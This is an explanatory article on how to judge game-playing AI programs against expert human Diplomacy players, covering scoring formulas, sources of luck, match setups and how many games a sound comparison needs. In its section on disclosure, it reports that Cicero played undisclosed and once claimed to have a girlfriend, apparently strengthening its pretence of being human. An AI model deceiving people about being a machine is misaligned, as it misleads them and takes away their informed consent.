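# Judging how well a game-playing AI plays against expert humans when results are noisy

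## The game, the score and the sources of noise

Researchers have used games to measure artificial intelligence for decades, partly because anyone can check the result. But a result is only indirect evidence of how well someone played. In games with several players, simultaneous moves or hidden cards, the final score depends on the starting position, the other players' choices and chance, as well as the quality of a player's decisions. A program that beats strong humans over a few dozen games may be better than they are, or just lucky. Evaluators have developed methods for telling skill from luck, including match design, statistical corrections for luck and expert review of single moves.

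It is unusually hard to judge how well an AI plays the board game Diplomacy against expert humans. The game has seven players and no dice. An online game commonly takes a month or two, so there are few games against experts.

### How Diplomacy works

In Allan B. Calhamer's game Diplomacy, each player controls one European power in the years before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each power starts with three centres (Russia has four) and one army or fleet on each. The other 12 centres start unowned. A power can keep as many units as it has centres. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright, which players call a solo.

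Each game year has two movement turns, spring and fall. On every turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across water. All units are equally strong and only one fits in a province, so a lone unit can't push out another. If two units with equal support try to enter the same province, both stay where they were (a standoff, or "bounce").

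Players break the deadlock with support orders. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's, and two units beat one. The supported unit may belong to a different player, but the support order has to match the move that player actually writes. An enemy can usually cancel the support by attacking the supporting unit.

According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders on one turn, so no human or machine player looks at them all.

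In full-press Diplomacy, the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn and may promise anything, since no agreement is binding. Meta's Diplomacy team explains in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the paper on its full-press program Cicero, that standoffs often leave a player unable to advance alone, so much of the skill lies in finding partners. No-press Diplomacy, or "gunboat", removes the talking, so players can signal only through their orders, for instance by giving a neighbour unrequested support.

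### Turning a final position into a score

A solo win scores 100% and everyone else gets nothing. Most games end without one, either because the survivors agree to a draw or because the organisers stop play at some date. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) names two common formulas for scoring the final position in these games.

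Draw-size scoring gives every surviving player an equal share. It follows the older official rules, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), under which all players with pieces left "share equally in a draw". Sum-of-squares scoring squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of all the squares. Here is one invented final position under both:

| Power | Centres | Centres squared | Sum-of-squares score | Draw-size score |
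| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 12 | 144 | 49.0% | 20% |
| Turkey | 9 | 81 | 27.6% | 20% |
| Germany | 7 | 49 | 16.7% | 20% |
| England | 4 | 16 | 5.4% | 20% |
| Russia | 2 | 4 | 1.4% | 20% |
| Austria, Italy | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

France has a third more centres than Turkey but a 78% higher score. The hobby blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020) criticises sum-of-squares scoring for exaggerating small gaps like this. Draw-size scoring has the opposite problem, because many players finish with the same score. It also encourages what *Tournament Scoring* calls draw-whittling, where players gang up on the weakest survivor to make the remaining shares bigger.

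The scoring formula therefore changes what counts as a good move. Suppose Turkey eliminates Russia by taking its last two centres before the game stops. England's score rises from 20% to 25% under draw-size scoring. Under sum-of-squares, England's score falls from 5.4% to 4.8%, and France's from 49.0% to 43.6%. Helping Turkey eliminate Russia is thus a good move for England under draw-size scoring but a bad one under sum-of-squares.

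Published results move with the formula too. Gray and colleagues entered their no-press program SearchBot in 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, most of them with draw-size scoring. Its average was 26.6%. When Gray and colleagues scored the same 116 games by sum-of-squares, the formula they had trained it on, the average rose to 30.9%. That is four points of difference without a single changed order. (The human opponents were mostly playing for draw-size points, so the higher figure isn't quite what SearchBot would have scored in a sum-of-squares event.)

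Under either formula, the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so they always average 1/7, or 14.3%. A player exactly as good as the six opponents, with a country drawn at random, will therefore average 14.3% in the long run, and this is the usual baseline for Diplomacy programs. A strong program's opponents average less than this. SearchBot's 26.6% left 73.4% for the six humans, or about 12.2% each, so it scored a little over twice as much as its average opponent.

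### What "strength" means

A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing actions, and it may assign probabilities to several of them. A *value function* estimates the score each player can expect from a given position. For example, Gray and colleagues printed one run of SearchBot's calculation for the first turn of a game. Its policy for Turkey assigned a probability of about 83% to a set of orders that sends the army in Smyrna to Armenia, and 3% to the same set with that army going to Constantinople. SearchBot estimated Turkey's final score at 13.8% after the first set of orders and 12.8% after the second.

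*Expected score* is the average a player would get over infinitely many games against a stated set of opponents. Researchers estimate it by averaging the scores from the games they have, and they report a *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many. SearchBot's standard error after 116 games was 3.2 percentage points. The two Turkish openings differ by one point, so showing which is better from results alone would take a very long time.

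Strength is expected score against a stated *reference population* of players, under a stated scoring formula and ending rule. The population has to be stated because changing it can change which of two programs is stronger. Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, a program that chooses whatever scores best if everyone else plays like a network that imitates humans. One BRBot among six copies of that imitation network averaged 69.3%, against 52.7% for SearchBot in the same seat. But one BRBot among six SearchBots averaged 11.1%, while one SearchBot among six BRBots averaged 17.2%.

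### Where the noise comes from

The players draw their countries at random, which Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) calls "the only element of chance in the game". The draw matters because human players in the webDiplomacy records averaged 11.0% as Austria and 18.2% as Turkey. The rules include no other element of chance, but most of the variation in results has other causes.

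Players add their own randomness, because orders are simultaneous and a predictable player is easy to beat. For example, suppose that on a fall turn a Russian army in Silesia is next to two empty German centres, Berlin and Munich. Germany's only army close enough to reach either city is in Kiel. If both armies go for the same city, they bounce and Germany keeps both centres. If they go for different cities, Russia captures one.

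Suppose Russian players in this position choose Berlin eight times in ten. Covering Berlin is then the better order, because it saves the centre 80% of the time, compared with 20% for covering Munich. But in this game, Russia moves to Munich. The German player who covered Berlin loses a centre and a unit, and may be weaker for the rest of the game. A worse player who covered Munich would have lost nothing.

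Germany shouldn't always cover Berlin either, because a Russian player who notices will take Munich every time. If the two cities are worth the same, the only German policy Russia can't exploit is to toss a coin to decide which one to cover. This keeps both cities half the time, whatever Russia does. So two equally good players can face the same position, follow the same policy and get different results.

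Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed some of SearchBot's games for Gray and colleagues. In one, the program was playing Germany and ordered a bounce in Belgium that Goff thought would work nine times in ten. The tenth time, he wrote, "it is a train wreck", because an English unit retreats into Holland and France is angry as well. The bounce worked, but we can learn very little from that about whether the order was good, because the answer depends on whether nine modest gains outweigh one disaster.

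The other six players also affect the result. Later in the same game Turkey attacked Russia, which Goff called "a terrible move", and from that point he expected a German solo, which happened. He gave the program nine out of ten for its play, but wrote that bad Turkish errors had given it the chance. In another game he gave its Italy three out of ten. Italy still survived, helped by France and Germany falling out over their spoils and by Turkey not taking Italy's centres at the end.

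Choosing the right ally and being ready when a neighbour blunders are a large part of the skill of Diplomacy, so not all of this is luck. But from one game, an evaluator can't cleanly separate a blunder the player was waiting for from one the player benefited from by luck.

The last source of noise is the date on which the game stops. In the position above, France holds 12 centres and 49% of the score. If the game ran for two more years, France might win a solo and score 100%, or a coalition might cut it down to eight centres, though its decisions up to now would be the same in either case.

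Organisers differ in how they decide when a game ends. Meta's team stopped every Cicero game at the end of the game year 1908. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament with random endings. Each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, then a 40% chance each year after that. The players knew these odds. About 41% of games (0.8⁴) should have continued past the start of 1912, but the contractor who ran the event stopped many of the first 80 or so games too early, until the researchers noticed. The researchers' programs had trained for the intended distribution of endings, so they played a slightly different game for over a third of the tournament.

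### Two players and seven

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins whatever the other loses, good play can be defined without reference to a population of players. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. If Anna plays her half of an equilibrium, her opponent can do no better than to play the other half. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who does anything else leaves Anna at least as well off.

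Her equilibrium result is therefore a floor on her average result. In a balanced game, where neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns on each side, that floor is breaking even, so Anna can still lose any single game, but no opponent can beat her on average. A policy with the highest possible floor is called a *minimax* policy.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, illustrate minimax play with rock-paper-scissors, where the minimax policy is to pick each option a third of the time. On average, this policy breaks even against any opponent. In a complicated game like poker, a minimax policy tends to make money because opponents make mistakes.

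With seven players the argument fails, because an opponent's departure from equilibrium can hurt Anna. The scores still add up to a fixed total, but what one opponent gives up can now go to another opponent. Two neighbours who change plans together may both gain at her expense. If all six decide to eliminate her at the start, they have at least 18 units against her three or four, and even excellent play will leave her with a score close to zero. The score she can guarantee is therefore far below 14.3%.

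A second difficulty arises even when no players collude. A game with many players can have many equilibria, and strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm use the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but the pattern can start anywhere on the ring, so players who each work out a pattern separately will probably end up unevenly spaced.

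Support orders create the same problem in Diplomacy. Two allies may do equally well with either one attacking and the other supporting, but the attack fails if they choose different plans.

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA, a program that learned purely by playing itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games with top human players. A DORA trained by the same method for the seven-player game scored 11.0% when it played alone among six SearchBots, below the 14.3% baseline. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. The researchers then trained a second DORA from a different random start. When one version played among six copies of the other, it scored only 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which version was alone. They think separate training runs may settle on different, incompatible equilibria, which fits these results well.

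In the seven-player game, a policy can play very well among policies like itself and badly among unfamiliar players, and no known theorem rules this out. Brown and Sandholm faced the same problem in six-player poker and gave up on a game-theoretic target. Their stated goal was a program that consistently beats human opponents, including elite professionals. Only games against those opponents can show whether a program meets that goal.

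## How matches against human players are set up

An evaluator who tests a Diplomacy program against people must decide how many seats the program gets, who fills the others, what those people know about their opponents, how long each turn lasts and when the game ends. Each choice can change the program's score even if its skill stays the same.

Three sets of games show how much these setups vary. In 2022, Meta's team entered Cicero in an online league without telling the other players. The same year, Bakhtin and colleagues held a 200-game no-press tournament to test Diplodocus, a program that learned by playing itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human habits. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero again in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, with people who knew they were playing with an AI.

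| | Cicero league | Diplodocus tournament | Cicero retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between players | Yes | No | Yes |
| Games | 40 | 200 | 24 |
| AIs per table | 1 | 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Humans | 82 people in 240 seats | 62 people in 1,200 seats | 69 seats |
| Did players know of the AI? | No | Yes, but not which player it was | Yes, but not which players |
| Time per turn | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
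| End of the game | After 1908 | Random, 1909 or later | Usually after 14 movement turns |

### The Cicero league

Cicero played its 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, where games took about two hours. Under sum-of-squares scoring, it averaged 25.8% and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more. It also came first in a small tournament within the league. Meta AI cited two of these results on its public page about Cicero, the top 10% ranking and the score of "more than 2x the average score of its opponents".

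The 25.8% and the 12.4% are really one result. If a single AI averages *s*, the other six players share what is left and average (1 − *s*)/6. For Cicero this is 74.2% divided by six, or 12.4%. The AI has more than double its opponents' average when

*s* > 2(1 − *s*)/6,

which simplifies to 8*s* > 2, or *s* > 25%. "More than double the average human score" is therefore just another way to write "more than 25%". Compared with the 14.3% that an average player would get, Cicero scored 1.8 times as much.

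Cicero's average score was just above the 25% threshold. If it had scored 10% instead of 50% in one of its 40 games, its average would have been 24.8%, and Meta couldn't have written "more than double", though nobody would have judged the program to be much weaker.

A standard error would have shown readers how uncertain the results against humans were, but Meta's team didn't publish one. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists each player's average score and number of games without error margins, but it gives margins for games between programs, such as 32.0% ± 1.7% for Cicero against six copies of a program that imitates humans.

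They also don't state how many people played more than one game, so a reader can't tell from the text what Cicero was in the top 10% of. The list of scores settles it: there were 46 such players, counting Cicero, and Cicero came fourth. Here is its rank with other minimum numbers of games:

| Minimum games | Players, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Rank as a share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
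| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12.0% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 8.7% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 8.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 10.5% |

Requiring a minimum number of games is sensible, because one game is very little evidence of a player's skill, and six of the nine people who averaged more than Cicero had played only one. But Cicero is in the top 10% with a minimum of two or three games and slightly outside it with a minimum of one or five.

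In the same list, the 18 humans who played five or more games averaged 14.4% across their 129 seats, and the other humans averaged 10.0%. The occasional players therefore lowered the human average. Cicero scored 1.8 times as much as the regulars, rather than double as with all humans, which is still a big lead. One regular did better than Cicero, averaging 35.1% over 11 games.

### Ranking by the best three games

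The tournament that Cicero won had eight games and 21 entrants. Each entrant could play up to six games, and the organisers ranked everyone by the average of their best three.

This rule rewards variable play, because a very bad result doesn't affect a player's score once they have three good ones. Suppose a steady player scores 25% in every game, while a gambler scores 50% in four games out of ten and nothing in the rest, which averages 20%. After six games each, the steady player's best three average 25%, and the gambler's best three average about 36% in expectation. The gambler is the weaker player on average but finishes ahead whenever at least two of the six gambles succeed, which happens 77% of the time.

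Playing many games also helps. If the gambler plays only three, there is nothing to discard and the expected result falls back to 20%. Fifteen of the 21 entrants played four games or fewer, so they could discard at most one bad result.

Programs may gain more from such a rule than people do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero and played against Diplodocus in tournaments. When Diplodocus was Germany, it often built fleets early and left its border with France weak. This would have gone badly if France had attacked, but most French players didn't, and the opening did very well. Zijlstra suspects that experienced humans could raise their averages by copying it. He still doesn't play the full opening because, he says, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game".

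If Zijlstra is right, Diplodocus's gambles raise its average score as well as its variability, so they would help it under an ordinary ranking and help it more under a best-three rule. His example is about Diplodocus, though, and Meta's published averages don't show whether Cicero's scores varied more than the human players' did. Either way, Cicero's average over 40 games is much better evidence of its strength than the tournament win.

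### How many seats the AI gets

With one AI per table, its average score is easy to interpret, since the average across all seven players is 14.3%. But this arrangement gives the AI a small advantage in the rankings, because Cicero always faced six humans, while each human faced five humans and Cicero.

The size of this advantage depends on how strength turns into score. Suppose the players at a table share the score in proportion to their strength. Cicero would then be 2.1 times as strong as its average opponent. A human exactly as strong as Cicero, playing against Cicero and five average players, would expect a share of 2.1/(2.1 + 2.1 + 5), or about 23%. This person would score three percentage points below Cicero in the league table. The human just behind Cicero among the regulars averaged 24.5% over six games, so correcting for this advantage could swap their ranks, though six games are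 far too few to tell which of them was better.

Putting several copies of the program at each table changes the numbers much more. In the retest, Wongkamjan and colleagues seated two to four humans per game and filled the other seats with copies of Cicero. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which they describe as winning nearly always. But Cicero held 59% of the seats (99 of 168), so a copy would have won about 14 games even if it had been no better than the humans. Counted by seat, Cicero won 20% of the time and the humans at most 6%. Cicero was clearly the stronger player, but a reader who sees only "20 out of 24" will overestimate its advantage.

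The number of copies of a program at the table also affects average scores. If *m* copies play, they can't average more than 1/*m*, so even a perfect program with four of the seven seats can't beat 25%. If the copies average *s*, the humans average (1 − *ms*)/(7 − *m*). The program therefore needs an average of 2/(7 + *m*) to double the human average, a threshold that falls as *m* rises and is 18.2% with four copies. Claims that a program doubled the human average are comparable between studies only if the number of copies is the same.

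One Cicero among six humans also has to fit in with human habits of alliance and betrayal, whereas a human among four Ciceros has to fit in with Cicero's. DORA's results against other programs suggest that this effect can be large, since a single outsider did very badly among six copies of its opponent.

The retest was also small enough for the draw of countries to matter. Humans played France 14 times and England only five. France is a strong country to play. In 180 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran between copies of Cicero, playing France was worth 2.8 more supply centres than playing Russia. The draw therefore probably helped the humans, so it doesn't explain Cicero's lead. In matches between programs, an evaluator can give every country the same number of games, as Brown and colleagues did with 40 games for each of the seven, but this is harder to ask of human volunteers.

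### Who the humans are

In a two-player game, researchers can look for the best player in the world and arrange a match. They did this in Stratego, a board game in which each player's pieces are hidden from the other. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four.

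A similar evaluation in Diplomacy would require six champions at once, for dozens of games, and the result would still depend on how the six dealt with one another. In practice, researchers use the players who are available. Bakhtin and colleagues recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and their players ranged from beginners to experts. Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited from online Diplomacy forums. Meta's team joined an existing league and played against whoever took part.

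The Diplodocus tournament is the better of the two 2022 events for measuring a program against known opponents. Its 62 humans filled 1,200 seats, or about 19 each, and 39 of them played at least five games. In the Cicero league, 82 people filled 240 seats, about three each, and 37 of them played only once. With so few games per person, it is hard to tell the league's experts from people who happened to do well once.

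But playing more games per person doesn't make a mixed field an expert one. In both events, a program could raise its average by beating beginners, and an overall average doesn't distinguish this from playing well against experts. "Human-level" in the title of Meta's paper means the level of the people who played in one blitz league in the autumn of 2022.

### Anonymity

Players in the league and in the Diplodocus tournament couldn't see who their opponents were. At the start of a game, players have no special reason to attack one neighbour rather than another. If they knew which player was the bot, they could easily all target it, for reasons that have little to do with how well it plays. Bakhtin and colleagues gave this as a reason for hiding identities.

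A drawback of anonymity is that it removes reputation from the game. People who play together regularly remember who keeps promises and who attacks early, and Bakhtin and colleagues consider this knowledge a significant part of Diplomacy. Anonymity also makes it difficult to learn a program's weaknesses. The person who played Cicero in 11 league games had to start from scratch each time, unless they recognised its style. Niemeijer, by contrast, knew which opponent he was studying in all 20 games. The league result therefore reflects how Cicero plays against people who don't know which player it is, and who can take longer to find its weaknesses.

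### The disclosure problem

Researchers who hide which player is the AI still have to decide whether to tell people that there is one. Meta's team didn't tell them, and nobody in the league knew that Cicero was in their particular game. The webDiplomacy site does have a general notice that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not disclosing that Cicero was a bot. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a human, and they thought disclosure would spoil the measurement because people treat a known bot differently. Some evidence for the second reason came from the team's earlier no-press experiments, in which a number of players said they had tried to find the bot specifically to attack it. Players might instead favour a known bot, for instance because they expect it to be honest.

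No message during the league's 40 games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. After a game, one person wondered in chat whether a Cicero account was a bot, but this didn't lead anyone else to identify Cicero.

The participants could not give informed consent to playing with Cicero, because Meta's team told them all about it only after the research was over. By then, they had spent hours negotiating with a program they took for a person. The team did ask for permission to publish their conversations with Cicero, and offered to talk to them.

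*AI Deception* (2023) describes a conversation in which Cicero pretended to have a girlfriend, and suggests that this may have increased the other player's trust in it as a supposed human. If so, some of Cicero's 25.8% score came from the trust that people give to other people, and Cicero would score lower if everybody knew it was a program.

As a compromise, Bakhtin and colleagues told players in the Diplodocus tournament that every game had exactly one AI in it, but not which player it was. People could decide beforehand whether to take part. This works fairly well in no-press games, where players see only each other's orders. Players who tried to identify the bot in Meta's earlier no-press games often couldn't.

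Hiding which players are computers works less well when players can talk. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people during the game to guess which opponents were computers. They measured the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of bots a player identifies with the share of accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The average was 0.58 at the end of the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game.

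The final figure is less impressive than it looks because there were so many bots. At a table with four copies of Cicero, a player who accused all six opponents would get an F-score of 0.8. Returning players did better than first-timers, which is better evidence that people were learning to recognise Cicero.

Players who knew about Cicero also lied to it more often than to other humans. They marked as lies 5.3% of their messages to Cicero (273 of roughly 5,150) and 2.0% of their messages to other humans (45 of roughly 2,280). Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by the total number of human messages, which exaggerates the contrast. Players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, about twice the rate for messages from humans.

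This fits Meta's worry that people treat a known bot differently, although Cicero kept winning. It doesn't show how much disclosure lowered Cicero's score, because the retest also differed from the league in the number of bots, the length of the turns and the mix of players.

A league should be able to measure the effect of disclosure properly. Before the season, it could ask its members whether they agree to play AIs in some unmarked games, and then reveal the AI's presence in a random half of those games. The effect would be the difference in the program's score between the two halves, and every player would have consented in advance. None of these three studies did this.

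### Pay and time limits

Prize money for good results would encourage people to play seriously, but in Diplomacy it also encourages cheating. Two friends in the same game can agree that one will give up supply centres to the other, and split the prize afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues paid their players by the hour instead, to make this less tempting. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours. But flat pay gives people no financial reason to keep trying in a bad position late in the game, so the evaluator has to rely on their pride to keep them playing seriously.

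Time limits matter most in full-press games, where a human may have to keep up six conversations and write orders in a five-minute turn. Meta's team gave Cicero a separate machine for its conversation with each opponent and another to update its orders, so it could talk to every opponent at once. It could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds.

In the league, Cicero sent about 130 messages per game and received about 160 from its six opponents together. In the retest, Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and the humans about 107, even though turns were twice as long. Wongkamjan and colleagues think the volume of messages may have overwhelmed inexperienced players early in the game, and suggest trying 15-minute turns.

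Short turns can also hide a program's faults. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself or its own plans. Meta's team suggests that people didn't find this suspicious partly because they were in a hurry and partly because humans make similar mistakes. With a day for each turn, as in many online games, an opponent could reread the whole conversation. Meta's team expects longer negotiations to be a harder test, so the 25.8% shouldn't be assumed to apply to slow games.

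### When the game stops

Everyone in the Cicero league could know that the game would end after 1908, so a player could betray an ally on the last turn without fear of revenge. In the invented position from the scoring table, Turkey has nine centres and Germany seven. If Turkey takes one German centre on the last turn, its sum-of-squares score rises from 27.6% to 33.3%. A player who prepares for the last turn better than the others will do well in such a league, but this skill is worth less in a game that might continue.

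A random end to the game makes the betrayal risky. Under the Diplodocus tournament's rules, there was an 80% chance that play would continue after 1908, so Turkey would probably have had to face an angry Germany in 1909. On average, the rules allowed about three more game years than the league's did, unless somebody won outright first. Longer games give a slow, sound strategy more time to work.

This is why it matters that the contractor stopped too many of the first 80 or so games between 1909 and 1911. The mistake affected everyone at a table, so it didn't obviously favour the programs over the humans, but players who had built up a position for the later years lost the chance to use it.

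Shortening some of the games could also have distorted the comparison between programs. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, BRBot and DORA for 50 games each, and if one program played more of the shortened games than another, their averages are not strictly comparable. Comparing the programs' averages over only the later 120 games would be a simple check.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

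No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a Diplomacy program against strong human players. In the collection Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, the evidence on Diplomacy experts still concerns Cicero and Diplodocus, both from 2022.

Recent Diplomacy research has mostly used programs for all the players. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained for no-press play, which its developers tested alone against six copies of another program. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports Diplomacy experiments in which language models such as GPT-4o control one or several countries. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software for running any language model in full-press games, and cites Cicero for human-level performance. In an experiment in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave extra strategic advice to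 the model playing France and the standard instructions to all the others. Researchers can easily run as many of these games as they like, but the results measure how well a program plays only against other programs.

The closest recent test with humans used a different game. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a four-player game that O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues designed based on the board game Risk, in which players negotiate privately and each has a secret objective. Forty students and faculty members at the researchers' university played 82 games, with one human against three language models in each. The humans knew the rules but not which models they were facing. They won 41.5% of the games, where an average player would win 25%.

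O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same 82 starting positions with a language model in the human's place, which no Diplomacy study with humans has done. A mixture of six models won 22.0% of these games, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest in the test, won 44.6%. Because the starting positions are the same, a lucky draw can't explain the difference between the human and the model.

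The people in this study had never seen the game before, and none played it more than six times. The best model was about as good as clever beginners. A game invented this year has no experts to compare the model with, unlike Diplomacy, which has had serious players for decades.

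## How many games are needed

Meta's team gave no standard error for Cicero's 25.8%, but readers can estimate one from the standard errors that Bakhtin and colleagues published for their no-press tournament.

### From the spread of single games to a margin of error

A player's *standard deviation*, or spread, is the typical distance between their score in one game and their long-run average. If the spread is *σ* and the games are independent of one another, then after *n* games

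standard error = *σ*/√*n*.

A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured average to 1.96 above it. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true expected score.

Here are some results from the Diplodocus tournament. Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low are two versions of the program, and training kept the "High" version closer to human play. The letters stand for anonymous human players. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

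| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | 95% interval | Spread per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points | 19% to 35% | 28 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 18% to 34% | 28 |
| Human A | 13 | 25% | 6 | 13% to 37% | 22 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 | 15% to 31% | 28 |
| Human B | 57 | 22% | 3 | 16% to 28% | 23 |
| Human C | 51 | 17% | 3 | 11% to 23% | 21 |
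| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 7% to 19% | 21 |

Rearranging the formula gives a spread of 4 × √50, or about 28 points. The published 4 could be rounded from anything between 3.5 and 4.5, which puts the spread between about 25 and 32 points.

A spread of 28 points is about twice an average player's score. SearchBot's record on webDiplomacy helps explain why it is so large. Gray and colleagues report that SearchBot had 16 wins, 43 draws and 57 losses in 116 games. To average 26.6% overall, it must have averaged about 35% in its draws. Scores of 100%, 35% and 0% in those proportions have a spread of 33 points, close to the 34 implied by SearchBot's published standard error. The 16 wins made up 14% of the games but more than half of the total score, so two more or two fewer wins would have moved the average by over a percentage point.

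Cicero played 40 games and Diplodocus played 50. If Cicero's scores varied as much as Diplodocus's, its standard error was 4 × √(50/40), or about 4.5 points, and its 95% interval runs from 17% to 35%. The true standard error could differ because Cicero played with messages and its games all stopped after 1908, which left less time for solo wins. If Cicero's scores varied as much as SearchBot's, which had a larger spread, the standard error would be 5.5 points.

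Cicero's average was 2.6 standard errors above the 14.3% baseline, so the league is good evidence that Cicero was better than the average player there. It is very weak evidence that Cicero's expected score was above 25%, the score at which it would double its opponents' average, because its measured average was less than a fifth of a standard error above 25%.

Comparing Cicero's 25.8% with its opponents' 12.4% instead of with 14.3% doesn't make the evidence stronger. The gap grows from 11.5 points to 13.4, but its standard error grows by the same factor of 7/6, because every point Cicero gains by luck also comes off its opponents' total.

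### Telling two players apart

When evaluators compare two players, both averages are noisy. If the two sets of games are independent, the standard error of the difference between the averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Diplodocus-High beat Human B by five points, with a standard error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. It beat Human A by two points, with a standard error of seven. Gaps like these are common between equally good players. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is much harder to explain by luck.

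Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results "do not conclusively demonstrate that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players", and that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. They claim that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this particular group of players.

How many games would have settled it? The answer depends on the size of the gap an evaluator wants to detect, and on how often the evaluator is willing to miss it. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, each player needs

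*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

games, where *d* is the true gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a spread of 28 points and a gap of five, this is 2 × 784 × 7.84/25, or about 490 games each.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives 72 hours as the total playing time for Cicero's 40 games, or 1.8 hours per game. At that speed, the formula gives the following:

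| True gap | Games to compare one player with the 14.3% baseline | Games *each* to compare two players | Hours of play for both players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 60 | 120 | 440 |
| 5 points | 250 | 490 | 1,800 |
| 2 points | 1,540 | 3,070 | 11,000 |
| 1 point | 6,150 | 12,300 | 44,000 |

The baseline comparison takes half as many games per player because the baseline has no noise.

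For a gap of five points, the two players need 980 games between them, or 490 each. With six humans at each table, these games would take over 10,000 hours of human time. Wongkamjan and colleagues needed more than 200 human-player hours for 24 games. A program can play many games at once, but a human expert would have to play 490 games one at a time, which would take about 880 hours, or 22 forty-hour weeks. Cicero played 40 games in eight weeks, and at that rate 980 games would take nearly four years.

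Cicero's 40 league games were about enough to show that a strong program is better than the average player, since detecting a lead of 11.5 points over the baseline with 80% power takes about 46 games. They were far too few to rank such a program among the best players.

Playing too few games also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose one player is truly five points better than another and each plays 50 games. The standard error of the gap is 5.6 points, so a measured gap is significant only if it is at least 11 points. This will happen about 14% of the time, and in those cases, if the better player comes out ahead, the measured gap will be more than twice the real one.

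Games between programs are much easier to run than games against people. Bakhtin and colleagues ran 1,000 for each program against a mixed population of other programs. Diplodocus-Low averaged 29%, Diplodocus-High 28% and BRBot 18%, each with a standard error of one point. The ten-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is about seven standard errors of the difference. Bakhtin and colleagues cite these results as support for the ordering in the human tournament. The support is useful, but BRBot might do relatively better or worse against people.

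### When a test finds no difference

A small sample can also make a program look equal to its opponents. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, a program that plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds a private hand of digits, and players bid on how many times a digit appears across all the hands. If everyone else challenges a bid and the bidder lets it stand, the players count. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

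Solly played 100 three-player hands against pairs of people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. It won 0.17 units per hand on average, with a standard error of 0.15. If Solly and the humans were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur 27% of the time, so Dewey and colleagues couldn't reject that hypothesis.

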